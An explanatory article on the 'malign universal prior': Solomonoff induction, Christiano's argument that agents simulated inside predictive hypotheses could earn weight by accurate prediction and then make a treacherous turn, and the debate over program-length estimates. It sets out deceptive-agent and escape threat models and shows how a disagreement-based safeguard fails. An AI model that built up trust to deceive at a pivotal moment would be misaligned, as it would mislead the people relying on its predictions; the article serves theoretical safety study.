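# The malign universal prior and early worries about agents inside language models

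## Universal prediction and the terms the argument uses

The universal prior is a mathematical rule for predicting any sequence of data. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor built on this rule might put much of its weight on programs that contain agents, and that these agents could predict accurately for a long time and then distort one prediction that matters. In 2022 and early 2023 several writers asked whether something similar could happen in language models such as GPT, which also learn by predicting.

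### Programs as hypotheses

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory (roughly, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object), published the scheme in 1964. When the data are a string of 0s and 1s, a hypothesis is a program that takes no input and prints bits. It remains a candidate as long as its output matches the data so far, and the next bit it prints is its prediction. The program can use any computation to produce its bits. It might run a one-line loop, or simulate a universe and read the bits off some object in it.

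The description length of a string is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. It is also called Kolmogorov complexity and usually written K. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a number made of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop can print the 9s, while the shortest program for the random number usually has to contain all thousand digits.

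The universal prior gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is less arbitrary than it looks. Feed a computer coin flips in place of a program, and the chance that the first L flips spell out one particular L-bit program is exactly 2^-L. The probability of a string x is the chance that a computer programmed at random in this way prints something that begins with x:

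M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if any bits were cut off the end. Without that condition, the sum would repeatedly count the same program with different junk bits at the end.

In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang starts from the coin flips. He assumes only that some program generated our world's history and that we have no idea which. Lang points out that a hypothesis can then gain weight from one short program or from an enormous number of longer ones. Hypotheses can also be probabilistic ("each bit is 1 with probability 0.7"). A mixture of these, each weighted by 2^-K, gives the same probabilities as M up to a constant factor.

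This rule does not penalize running time, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) relies heavily on this point. A program that repeats a step 10^100 times can be shorter than one that repeats it some irregular thirty-digit number of times, because the round number has a shorter description. Similarly, simulating the entire universe from its beginning may take fewer bits than simulating the Earth alone, because the universe probably had a simpler starting state.

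The probabilities for the bit after 0101 are the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011, each divided by their sum. The example below assumes that only four programs exist and uses invented lengths for them.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight, in units of 2^-14 | First five bits printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 | 64 | 00000 |
| Print 01 over and over | 10 | 16 | 01010 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 13 | 2 | 01011 |
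| Print 01011 over and over | 14 | 1 | 01011 |

Before any data arrive, the all-zeros program has 64 of the 83 units. The second bit, a 1, rules it out. After 0101, three programs remain with 19 units between them, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/19, or 84%, and the probability that it is 1 is 16%. If it is 1, the 10-bit program is also ruled out, and the weights of the remaining two are in a ratio of 2 to 1.

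The ratio between the weights of two deterministic programs stays the same as long as both match the data. For example, a 30-bit program that prints 01 a million times and then switches to 1s is 20 bits longer than the program that repeats 01 forever, so it has about a millionth of that program's weight. It still has about a millionth after both have predicted 1,999,999 bits correctly. The data eliminate competing programs that predict wrongly, but a program's past accuracy doesn't show what it will print next.

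### Why the predictor counts as ideal

The usual score for a probabilistic forecast is log loss, which is minus the logarithm (base 2 here) of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add, so the total loss on a string x is −log M(x).

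The main theorem follows in one short step. Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, a probability distribution with description length K. M is a weighted sum in which μ has weight about 2^-K and no term is negative, so M(x) is at least about 2^-K times μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms shows that the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most about K bits, however long the data continue. If K is 1,000, then after a million observations the predictor's average loss per observation is at most about a thousandth of a bit higher than that of a forecaster who knew the source from the start.

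In the toy example, when the alternating program is the true source and the four weights are scaled to add up to one, the predictor loses 2.1 bits on the second bit of data, about a quarter of a bit on the fifth, and nothing after that. The total of 2.4 bits is well below the allowance of 10.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the general version. When we average the forecasts of a pool of predictors and update their weights in the usual way, the average does worse than any member by at most −log w, where w is that member's starting weight. This holds for every sequence, including those no program could generate. If the pool contains every computable predictor, none of them can beat the average by more than a fixed number of bits, which depends on that predictor's starting weight. The universal predictor is ideal in this sense.

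The theorem limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Rathmanner and Hutter calculate that after n ones in a row, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^-K(n), which is higher when n is easier to describe. A 0 is more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because a program that breaks the pattern at a round number is shorter, though the probability is almost negligible in both cases. Commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) dispute whether such a limit leaves room for a well-timed false prediction.

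### Uncomputability and the choice of machine

No computer can run this predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that simplifies an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose some computable predictor could learn every computable pattern. We can then construct a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor's loss is at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts the assumption.

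One can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2^-L to the estimate whenever an L-bit program prints x. The estimate only ever rises toward the true value, but nobody can know how much is still missing, because no general method distinguishes a program that has stalled from one that is slow. Forecasts are harder to approximate, because a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, and Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach the ratio steadily from below.

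Description length also depends on the choice of universal machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Any such language can run the programs of any other through an interpreter. If neither interpreter takes more than c bits, description lengths in the two languages differ by at most c. That constant hardly matters over a very long string, but it can greatly change the weight of a single program. If c is 100 bits, two versions of the prior may disagree about a program's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Xu therefore describes the universal prior as a collection of priors. The argument about agents depends on comparing the lengths of programs, so the choice of machine can affect it just as much.

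Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some machine. They treat such machines as rigged and ask for a "natural" one, meaning one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They also admit that no agreed reference machine exists.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two common replies from defenders of the prior are incompatible. One is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations are good enough in practice. Convergence holds for the uncomputable priors, but two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

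### Consequentialists and malign hypotheses

In this debate, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions to bring about what it wants, whereas in ethics the word means someone who judges actions by their outcomes. The agent's goals may be good. In a comment under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines consequentialists who care about human flourishing and try to influence predictions in another universe because they expect this to increase flourishing there.

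Such agents could arise in a program without anyone writing them into it. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. A program could contain only those rules and a starting pattern, and creatures with preferences might still evolve in the world it computes.

A hypothesis is malign if it predicts well because agents inside it choose to predict well, and if those agents can later use it to distort a prediction. The term is used more loosely for the prior as a whole. In Wyeth's post, a malign prior is one that contains adversarial subagents. Xu also requires that the agents will try to influence the prior's predictions and will be able to do so effectively. Xu's stricter sense is more useful because the prior gives every program some weight and so contains agents of every description. The dispute is over how much weight they have. The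 prior itself is a table of numbers with no intentions, and "malign" describes what would happen inside some of the programs in the table.

### Trained networks and the ideal

A GPT-style language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and for any stretch of text it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training software computes the log loss from the probability the model gave the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. (Some developers vary this method. According to AfterQuery's *What Happens During Model Pre-Training*, Olmo 3 uses standard next-token prediction, while DeepSeek trained a model to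 predict the token after next as well.) The theorem uses the same score, but its universal predictor keeps every program at once, each with a definite weight, and updates the weights by an exact rule as data arrive. Training a language model produces one network with one setting of its parameters, which has no list of hypotheses to eliminate and does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Many functions would fit the training text about equally well, and which of them the network computes depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others.

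Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his method could serve as a "gold standard" even though it is uncomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter agree, and compare it to searching every line of play in chess to the end of the game, which would give perfect moves but is infeasible. Deep Blue searched much smaller trees and still beat the world champion in 1997. On this view, machine learning could be gradually approaching the universal predictor, and a flaw in that predictor would be a reason to look for the same flaw in good approximations.

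Sterkenburg thinks that calling a network an approximation to the ideal conveys almost nothing about the network. For any learning method that a computer can run, one can pick a universal machine and a limit on computation under which that method counts as an approximation. The ideal is also of little use as advice to engineers, since every computable approximation gives up the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg also doubts that preferring short programs is what makes the universal predictor good. The proof of the bound needs only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Program length affects the size of the allowance for each hypothesis, which again depends on the machine.

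Some research on deep learning invokes Solomonoff. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters favour functions that are simple as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting and possibly significant, but sees it as one particular bias toward one particular kind of simplicity, and thinks researchers still have to work out how well it suits different kinds of data. If that is right, applying a result about the universal prior to a language model requires a separate argument about that model's inductive bias. Christiano doesn't equate the universal prior with a network's inductive bias either. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he describes fitting a neural network as implicitly using a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse.

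## The argument that agents inside hypotheses would steer a universal predictor

Christiano published the argument in a 2016 blog post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He wanted to know what the ideal predictor would believe about real data if nobody had to worry about running time, and he expected the answer to be stranger than most people realise. In his example, the builders of an AI record a string of bits from a camera, update the universal prior on that string, and use the predictions for decisions with large economic stakes. The argument then goes like this:

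1. A camera feed is costly to locate in our universe. The obvious hypothesis is a program that simulates the universe and reads off the bits the camera records. It has to contain the laws of physics, but it also has to specify how the camera turns light into bits, where the camera is and how it moves. Singling out the Earth among all the planets already takes a fair number of bits, and singling out one sensor on it takes many more.
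2. Simple laws, run for long enough, produce agents. A short program can compute a huge, lawful universe. If life appears somewhere in it and spreads, agents with preferences will eventually control most of that universe. The prior doesn't penalize the program for the time this takes.
3. The agents work out which ways of reading bits out of their universe are simple. Once they fully understand their own physics, they can ask how someone outside would extract a string with the shortest possible rule.
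4. They send useful predictions by those routes. They look for places in other universes where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They work out what data the predictor there will see, and write those data where a simple rule would read them.
5. Their program gains weight. It keeps matching the camera feed while other programs fail, and if it is shorter than the direct program it ends up with more weight than that program too.
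6. They distort a prediction that matters. At a moment of their choosing they write something false, and the people using the predictor act on it.

Christiano thought that agents of this kind clearly make up some part of the prior, but he was less sure how large a part. He guessed that they are probably the largest part, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses the prior to make a meaningful decision.

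In 2018, Vlad Mikulik reduced Christiano's argument to one premise and one conclusion. The "intended generator" of the camera's string is the program that simulates our universe and reads the camera. The premise is that for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the intended generator. The conclusion is that such programs then supply most of the string's prior probability. Mikulik found this plausible for some strings but doubted that it holds for most. On this reading, Christiano's evolved civilizations are one way to construct the reasoner, and the premise could be true even if that construction fails. The premise also doesn't imply the stronger claim that a false continuation of the data would become more probable than the true one.

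### How a detour can be the shortest program

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented programming language, python^10, to make it more plausible that simulating a foreign universe could be the short way to describe a camera on Earth. In this language, every letter or digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The interpreter replaces each run of ten with a single character, deletes the letters and digits that don't come in tens, and runs the result as ordinary Python.

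Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, fifty of which spell the command "print". But Python also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. Spelling exec takes forty letters, and the rest of the program can then be written as normal Python inside quotation marks, for a total of 66 characters. The saving is only one character here, but it becomes very large in a longer program because each further letter of code takes one character instead of ten.

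So nearly every shortest program in python^10 is a Python program behind a call to exec. If the designers of python^10 had given it a security guarantee that Python lacks, those programs wouldn't have it, because they would run in Python. Similarly, even if someone chose a universal machine on which all the obvious hypotheses are harmless, the shortest programs might still produce their output by simulating a universe with agents in it.

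Xu then lists four programs that would predict what a person types next:

- simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, and output what they type;
- simulate the whole Earth and pick out that person's typing;
- simulate the universe from its beginning and pick out the typing;
- simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

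Simulating the universe may take fewer bits than simulating the Earth, but the program then needs a long instruction to locate one keyboard in it. In the last program, the inhabitants of the other universe find the keyboard. If their universe is simpler than ours, this program could be the shortest of the four, and they could then alter what the simulated person types. The example doesn't show whether it is the shortest, which depends on the other universe.

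### Finding a channel to the outside

A program that simulates a world needs a rule for reading a string of bits out of it, called the output channel. In the Game of Life, the rule might output the state of one particular cell every thousand steps, whether some pattern is present in a region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. The same laws with a different readout rule make a different program, so a single civilization exists in many programs. These programs are identical from the inside, but the ones with short readout rules have most of the weight.

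The agents can't observe which rule applies to them, but they can estimate which rules are short. Christiano's example is a grid world that starts with a single live cell, where a very simple rule would read bits from that cell's location. Xu imagines an inhabitant of the Game of Life who tries to control the regions around the first live cells and assumes that the rule reports a cell's state directly, since reversing it would take extra instructions. Xu also describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's output by moving iron. This rule is far too long to have much weight, but simpler rules would work the same way.

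The agents can send a message through many channels at once and avoid those that would damage something they value. If two channels conflict, the agents can choose one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each extra bit in a rule halves its weight, so a few small regions of space might provide most of the available influence. The rest of the civilization could then carry on much as before.

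Christiano later retold this part as a story about humanity's distant descendants. They discover that their physics is a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only 22 internal states. They have simulated huge numbers of other civilizations and know that some use Turing machines to define a universal prior. After perhaps billions of years of study, they start writing sequences in any form a short rule might pick up, such as ultra-high-energy physics experiments, enormous structures in space or vast numbers of cameras. They never learn whether any of it worked, and they cannot control most readout rules.

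Christiano argues that the odds favor these people's signals over an ordinary camera on Earth, because they design their signals so that a short program can read them from outside their universe, and nobody designed the camera that way. In a reply, Michael Cohen argues that agents would know so little about the readout rule that they could influence the output only very imprecisely.

### Why imitating the data gains weight

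Christiano's reason for expecting the agents to gain weight is a standard fact about log scores. Let p be the universal prior for some particular machine. Let q be the distribution of the sequences that people feed into important uses of p, taken across all the universes where such uses exist, with more important uses counting for more. If sequences come from q, no forecaster gets a better average log score than one who forecasts with q itself. For any other distribution r,

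Σ q(x) log q(x) ≥ Σ q(x) log r(x)

where both sums run over all sequences x of a given length.

Suppose the agents imitate q. Each civilization picks an important use at random, with a probability that reflects its importance, and writes out the data it expects there. Let w be the starting weight of all the programs in which agents do this successfully. Together those programs contribute w·q(x) to the total p(x), so after the data x their weight is

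w(x) = w · q(x) / p(x)

and the logarithm of their weight has changed by log q(x) − log p(x). The inequality above, with p in place of r, shows that the average of this change over q is never negative. On average, then, the agents' log weight can only rise as data arrive.

This average covers every important use of the prior. On one particular camera feed, a program written for that camera may do better than q, because q has to spread its probability over all the other important feeds as well. The agents gain nothing if the rest of p already predicts these feeds as well as q does. The calculation also assumes that the agents can work out q, although q describes people using an uncomputable prior and the agents live inside computable programs. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that they can.

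### The anthropic update

The result for a single feed depends on how much of the agents' probability lands on it. The agents have an advantage here, which Christiano calls the anthropic update. (Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from where one finds oneself.) They know they can only influence predictors whose prior gives their own world substantial weight, and they don't care about predictions that affect nothing important. So they attend only to feeds that meet both conditions. A program that points directly at a camera, by contrast, has to pick it out from everything else in the universe, nearly all of which nobody is trying to predict.

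Xu describes the agents as trading accuracy on some sequences for accuracy on others, because no method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible sequences. But they lose no influence they wanted by predicting badly in a lifeless universe, or in one where nobody uses the prior.

The table below compares the two kinds of program, using invented lengths.

| What the program has to settle | Direct program, bits | Program with agents, bits |
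|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 100 | 100 |
| Rule for reading out the bits | 300 | 50 |
| Whether the agents attempt this (1 chance in about 1,000) | none | 10 |
| Which important feed they imitate | none | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 310 |

The program with agents has a 90-bit advantage, which gives it about 10^27 times the weight of the direct program. If it took 250 bits instead of 150 to single out this camera among all the important feeds, the agents' total would be 410 bits and the direct program would have about a thousand times their weight. The result therefore depends heavily on how many fewer bits it takes to find the camera among things that matter than among things in general. The row for whether the agents make the attempt matters much less. Christiano points out that a strategy with a probability of one in a thousand adds only 10 bits, so the argument doesn't need agents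 who are likely to behave this way.

A program without agents could try to make the same update by brute force, searching all universes for someone making an important decision with this prior and then outputting that person's data. Such a program would never act against its users. Christiano objects that it would have to contain a description of the prior, written in the prior's own language, and he expects that description to be much longer than the laws of the simplest universes. The agents don't need this description because their own physics gives them the information. If their world has an unusually short description on a certain machine, the predictors they can influence are the ones that use that machine.

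The pseudonymous writer interstice treated this point separately in 2020 and called it the lexical update. Let U′ be the machine that defines our prior. Both routes need bits to specify a notion of importance, and then to pick out our decision among the important ones. The program without agents also needs bits to describe U′ in the language of U′, and the route through agents saves exactly those bits. If a machine can describe itself very briefly, the agents gain little from the lexical update on that machine.

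Xu suggests a defence aimed at the anthropic update. The users of the prior could choose their universal machine using very precise historical data. Agents elsewhere would then have to simulate that history in detail to learn which version of the prior they face, and no civilization could count on the prior favouring it. This works only if such simulations require a lot of computation in every universe, and if agents in different universes can't coordinate to cover all the versions.

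### The false prediction

Christiano calls the last move a treacherous turn, a term for the point at which a system that has behaved well starts to pursue some other aim. He suspects that some agents would go on predicting accurately forever, but that most would have an agenda. Agents that make the turn lose their weight in the predictor, because the true data will eventually contradict the false prediction and rule their program out. They would therefore save the turn for a decision important enough to justify that loss. Xu's example is a decision about which program to write and run next, which the agents could use to get themselves running in our universe.

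*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the predictor that would give the agents such an opening. People ask it to predict the bits that a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year, and feed in the real bits when the year ends. They get a year's worth of thought immediately, but if they act on the prediction right away, they do so a year before the real bits could show that it was false.

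In a later comment, Christiano said this kind of behaviour depends on there being important decisions on which people can't get feedback, and on the prior containing malign agents who can recognise those decisions. A malign prior wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. He also thought the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it requires a predictor much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and he saw other good reasons to avoid building one.

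When a programmer writes a switch from correct to false predictions by hand, the switch makes the program longer, so it gets less weight than a program that never switches. This is the case for the program that prints 01 a million times and then changes to 1s. Xu argues that the same penalty need not apply to a program with agents in it, because that program specifies only laws, a starting state and a readout rule. Running the laws is enough for agents to evolve, realise that accurate predictions will earn them influence, and decide when to use it. A version that always predicts correctly might well be longer, because it would need extra instructions to keep the agents from ever switching to false predictions.

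The reply removes a penalty that malign hypotheses seemed to face, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the alternatives, which include a direct program with no agents in it and civilizations that never deceive anyone. The turn to deception also still carries a small penalty. If only one in eight of the civilizations that gain influence would ever use it to deceive, the deceivers have one-eighth of the whole group's weight, a penalty of three bits.

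### Objections about access, cost and rivals

The agents may be unable to influence the channels that simple rules read. Most of our universe is too far away for our signals to reach, so we couldn't control most of the places a simple rule might read from. In the Game of Life, a very short rule reads one cell from the first step onward. Agents appear only much later, after that channel has produced a long string they couldn't influence.

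Xu gives Christiano's reply that the direct program has the same problem. To predict what someone types after a certain date, a program has to start reading at that date, which also requires a complicated rule. The agents' channel only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. Specifying a late start may not take many bits, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The rule could also wait for a short trigger pattern that is unlikely to occur naturally, which would give the agents as much time to think as they want.

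This shows that both sides have the handicap, but not that it is equally large for both. Christiano notes that the agents act much later in history than the people who built the camera, and in a larger world with more going on, so a rule that looks for some interesting structure has more candidates to sort through. He considers this effect tiny compared with the agents' advantage of designing their signal to be easy to read.

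Some channels might be too fast to control. If a rule samples a cell at every tick of the Game of Life, the agents can't compute a new prediction between ticks. They could instead compute all their predictions beforehand and broadcast them later. But if no machine in their universe can set a cell at every tick, they would have to use the simplest channel they can control, which may have less weight.

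Another objection is that the agents would need computing power they could otherwise use for things they value. Although the prior ignores running time, the agents can't, because to choose their message they have to study other universes closely enough to find the important predictors and the data these will receive. Xu answers that the amount of computing needed is relatively fixed, while the number of universes the agents might influence is large. Some universes will also have much more computing power than others, and agents there could find it easy to predict how people in simpler universes use the prior.

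Xu treats the size of this burden as an empirical question, especially if the data depend on precise historical details. Christiano also regards this as the hardest part for the agents. He allows that the true universal prior, updated on real data, could be benign if only an exact simulation of history, requiring a great deal of computation, predicts the data well. That wouldn't protect an AI that merely reasons about the prior, because such an AI couldn't tell an exact history from a good imitation any better than the agents could.

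Rival civilizations might also push a decision in so many different directions that each would expect too little influence to bother trying. Xu doubts that their influence would be so evenly balanced. A single simple universe may outweigh all the others, and civilizations with different values will often care about different decisions. Even if a hundred equally influential civilizations want different outcomes from the same decision, each could act with 1% probability and expect about a hundredth of the resources at stake.

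Taken literally, that lottery is rather wasteful if the draws are independent. Exactly one civilization acts about 37% of the time, none acts another 37% of the time, and otherwise two or more act and interfere with each other. The civilizations might do better through acausal trade, an agreement between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's reasoning.

Christiano answers more generally that if hardly anyone manipulates the prior, the few who do gain a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join in. They stop joining only when manipulators already have most of the weight. As long as joining takes few resources, competition limits what each civilization gains but does not make the prior trustworthy. Mikulik adds that some agents may promote the true continuation of the data and others a false one. It is unclear which side would prevail, but either way the forecast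 would mostly reflect what the agents want rather than the process that generates the data.

The argument assumes that somebody uses the prior, or that the agents believe somebody does. Mikulik's doubts centre on this assumption, since hardly anyone would use the prior in its true form, and agents who realise that have little reason to spend resources on influencing it. Xu considers whether the threat would disappear if everyone concluded that the prior is malign and refused to use it, which would leave the agents nothing to influence. But a civilization with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone there thinks of the idea, before anyone notices the danger.

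Christiano imagines an AI that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract and makes its best guess about what the prior would predict, without anyone running all these programs. The agents then exist only in the AI's reasoning, and whether they have any reason to act becomes a question of decision theory. Their choices have to correlate closely enough with what the AI concludes they would choose. The argument is weaker if only a small fraction of agents reason this way, and he accepts that it fails if none do. He thinks it is most robust when the AI simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to manipulating the prior, because their commitments then causally affect the AI's predictions.

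## Estimates of how much weight such hypotheses would get

The argument depends on how many bits shorter the agents' programs are than the other programs that fit the data. A program that is 10 bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight, and one that is 30 bits shorter gets about a billion times. In the discussion of Mikulik's 2018 post, Christiano agreed with a critic that the conclusion depends entirely on these differences in length. Nobody can compute them, but several people have guessed, and some of their guesses differ by hundreds of bits.

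A predictor might be safe even if the malign explanation is a little shorter than the harmless one. One proposed safeguard makes the predictor stop and ask for guidance whenever hypotheses with a reasonable amount of weight disagree. In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano pointed out that this safeguard fails once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight. It therefore works only if the harmless explanation is at most about 30 bits longer than the malign one.

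### The cost of a world with agents

In 2016 Christiano expected that a Turing machine with two to four internal states could run a rich universe in which life would appear. He guessed that programs whose agents imitate important data together have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. That share corresponds to a starting penalty of at most 20 or 30 bits. The penalty for any single such program should be higher, because this estimate combines the weight of many programs and leaves out those that do nothing interesting.

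Xu estimates the length of one program, which runs the Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. A friend of Xu's estimated that the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square takes 8 bytes, at one bit per cell, and a rule such as "read this cell every so many ticks" might take 2 more. The total is 14 bytes, which Xu rounds up to 16, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.

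Sixteen bytes is 128 bits, which gives a weight of about 3 × 10^-39. Even 80 bits, the lowest figure Xu considers plausible, is 50 bits above Christiano's more cautious figure. Adding up the weights of many programs would make up some of this difference, but making up all of it would take about 2^50 programs of 80 bits each.

The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest one here. Xu supports it by noting that a ten-cell pattern can grow without limit in the Game of Life and that a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in a variant called HighLife. Growth and copying are far from intelligent life, and Xu doesn't identify any pattern in the 8-by-8 square that would lead to it.

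Another problem is that the 4-byte figure for the rules depends on the programming language. Xu takes the lowest count because agents can concentrate on predictors whose language happens to describe their world briefly. But someone worried about a particular predictor has to count in that predictor's language. If the Game of Life takes 96 bytes there, describing the same world takes 736 more bits.

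### What the sixteen bytes leave out

Xu compares the 16 bytes with the information a predictor would have by the time anyone used it for an important decision. Its data would reveal that observers exist, that they use the universal prior, which machine they use, and that this decision matters. Xu guesses that this takes at least a megabyte, or about 8 million bits, but admits that the reasoning may be backwards. On this estimate, describing a world with agents takes up a negligible part of any program that fits the data, which leaves nearly a million bytes for describing a world whose inhabitants want to influence this decision in particular.

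A commenter objected that the agents' program competes with the true explanation of the data, which in an orderly universe is much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte was meant as the data's description length after all possible compression. But then, by definition, no program shorter than a megabyte prints the data, with or without agents. The agents' program also needs the other 999,984 bytes, and much of that would go on singling out this data from everything else the agents might have broadcast. So the megabyte shows that a program has room for a world with agents, but not that such a program is shorter than the true explanation.

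Another commenter suggested a better way to count. The agents also have to pick out the Earth and the important decision, so most of the bits needed for that appear on both sides and cancel. The remaining difference is the number of bits saved by the anthropic update, minus the bits needed to specify the agents' own universe and output channel. Xu estimates that perhaps one universe in a million to a billion uses a machine that favours the agents' world, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which saves 10 more. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano used the example of one string in a quadrillion being worth influencing, which would save 50 bits instead of 10.

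The table puts these figures together in three ways.

| Figures used | Cost of the agents' world and channel, bits | Saving, bits | Position of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's throughout | 128 | 30–40 | Behind by 88–98 bits |
| Xu's, with one string in a quadrillion important | 128 | 70–80 | Behind by 48–58 bits |
| The same saving, with Christiano's starting weight | 20–30 | 70–80 | Ahead by 40–60 bits |

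The answer changes sign between the second and third rows, and it is large enough to be decisive in both. Xu's byte count alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion that agents would control much of the prior. That conclusion requires either a world with a much shorter description or a much larger saving.

### Steiner's two teams

In August 2022 Charlie Steiner proposed a saving that could reach a hundred million bits. He had been doubtful at first, because there seemed to be too few simple worlds to manipulate so many complicated ones. He changed his mind after estimating the program lengths, and gave his new conclusion a probability of about 85%. His main reservation was that some clever way of writing physical laws around an observer might favour the ordinary explanation.

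Steiner imagines a person whose senses deliver ten million bits a second for 80 years, or roughly 10^16 bits. He gives the name "Team Physics" to programs that explain these observations through ordinary physics, and "Team Manipulation" to programs that simulate some other universe full of agents who want to influence us.

Describing the Earth alone would cost Team Physics far too much, since even one bit for each of the planet's 10^51 or so electrons is vastly more than the observations contain. A program that simulates the whole universe and points to the observer needs three things:

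- The universe itself, which might take a few hundred bits.
- The kind of observer and a rule for reading out what it observes. A simple computer might take under a few thousand bits, and a human about 10^8, judging by the amount of functional DNA.
- A code that picks out this observer from all others of the same kind. The program doesn't have to store the observer's memories, because the code determines them.

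Steiner expects the last item to be the largest, because he counts observers across the branches of a quantum multiverse. Random quantum events leave slightly different versions of a person in different branches, and the code has to specify which version. A source such as a Geiger counter that produces one random bit a second would add 10^8 bits in about three years.

Team Manipulation needs a universe with unlimited computing power and a few places in it that the inhabitants would recognise as obvious, a rule for reading those places, and a code that marks which observations to continue. Steiner judges that the universes and reading rules take about as many bits for one team as for the other, so the main difference is in the codes. (This judgement seems fairer for a simple computer than for a human, since it isn't clear why the agents' program would need 10^8 bits to describe human anatomy.)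 Team Physics has to pick the observer out from all similar observers, while Team Manipulation only has to specify our universe and then pick the observer out from the people in it who use the universal prior.

Suppose there are N similar observers and n of them use the prior, and that specifying our universe takes C bits. Team Manipulation's lead is then roughly

log2(N) − log2(n) − C

If one observer uses the prior once, log2(n) is zero. With 10^8 bits for log2(N) and 300 for C, the agents are ahead by almost a hundred million bits, so Steiner concludes that a single pivotal use would be unsafe. If every similar observer uses it, the two logarithms cancel and the agents are 300 bits behind, so he thinks a prediction would probably be safe in that case. The exception is a user who stands out for some other reason, such as the first person in the universe to find a working predictor and base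 a momentous decision on it. Agents could identify that person with few bits, however many others came later.

The formula also shows that use of the prior wouldn't need to be close to universal. If one observer in a hundred used it, the agents would save only 7 bits, far fewer than the 300 they need to specify our universe.

The result for a single use depends on how one counts quantum branches. A commenter pointed out that the observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest volumes physicists consider meaningful, so specifying a location takes only around 600 bits, and specifying a moment takes around 200 more. Steiner accepted this for a classical universe but replied that the program must also specify the branch in a quantum one. With the commenter's figures, the agents would still lead by about 500 bits after a single use.

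The quantum figure may overstate Team Manipulation's lead, though. If the observer has an enormous number of versions with different memories, then so does a person who uses the prior once, and the agents have to match the memories of one particular version. Counting those versions as separate users makes n enormous as well. If one person in ten billion used the prior in each branch, the saving would be only 33 bits, and Team Manipulation would be behind again. The agents could avoid this only if a short description specified both the branch and the person.

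The same commenter doubted that a universe with enough computing power to simulate ours could have a short description. Steiner answered with a short program that runs all possible programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and so eventually gives each as many steps as it needs. The commenter still worried that the agents would have to finish all that computation before the simple place in their universe was read.

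Steiner thought his result was mostly a curiosity, since nobody has a universal predictor. Even in theory, his comparison leaves out programs that search for important decisions without any agents, and these could use the same short code as Team Manipulation. Michael Cohen had raised this possibility in 2021, and had also raised the more basic question of whether the agents could control anything.

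### Whether agents could aim at an output

Cohen models the universal prior with a Turing machine that computes on work tapes and writes its predictions on an output tape that it can never read back. Any agents exist in the patterns on the work tapes, so they can't observe anything that depends on the output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0 there and is otherwise identical. Agents who want the next bit to be a 1 therefore seem to have no reason to prefer one action over another.

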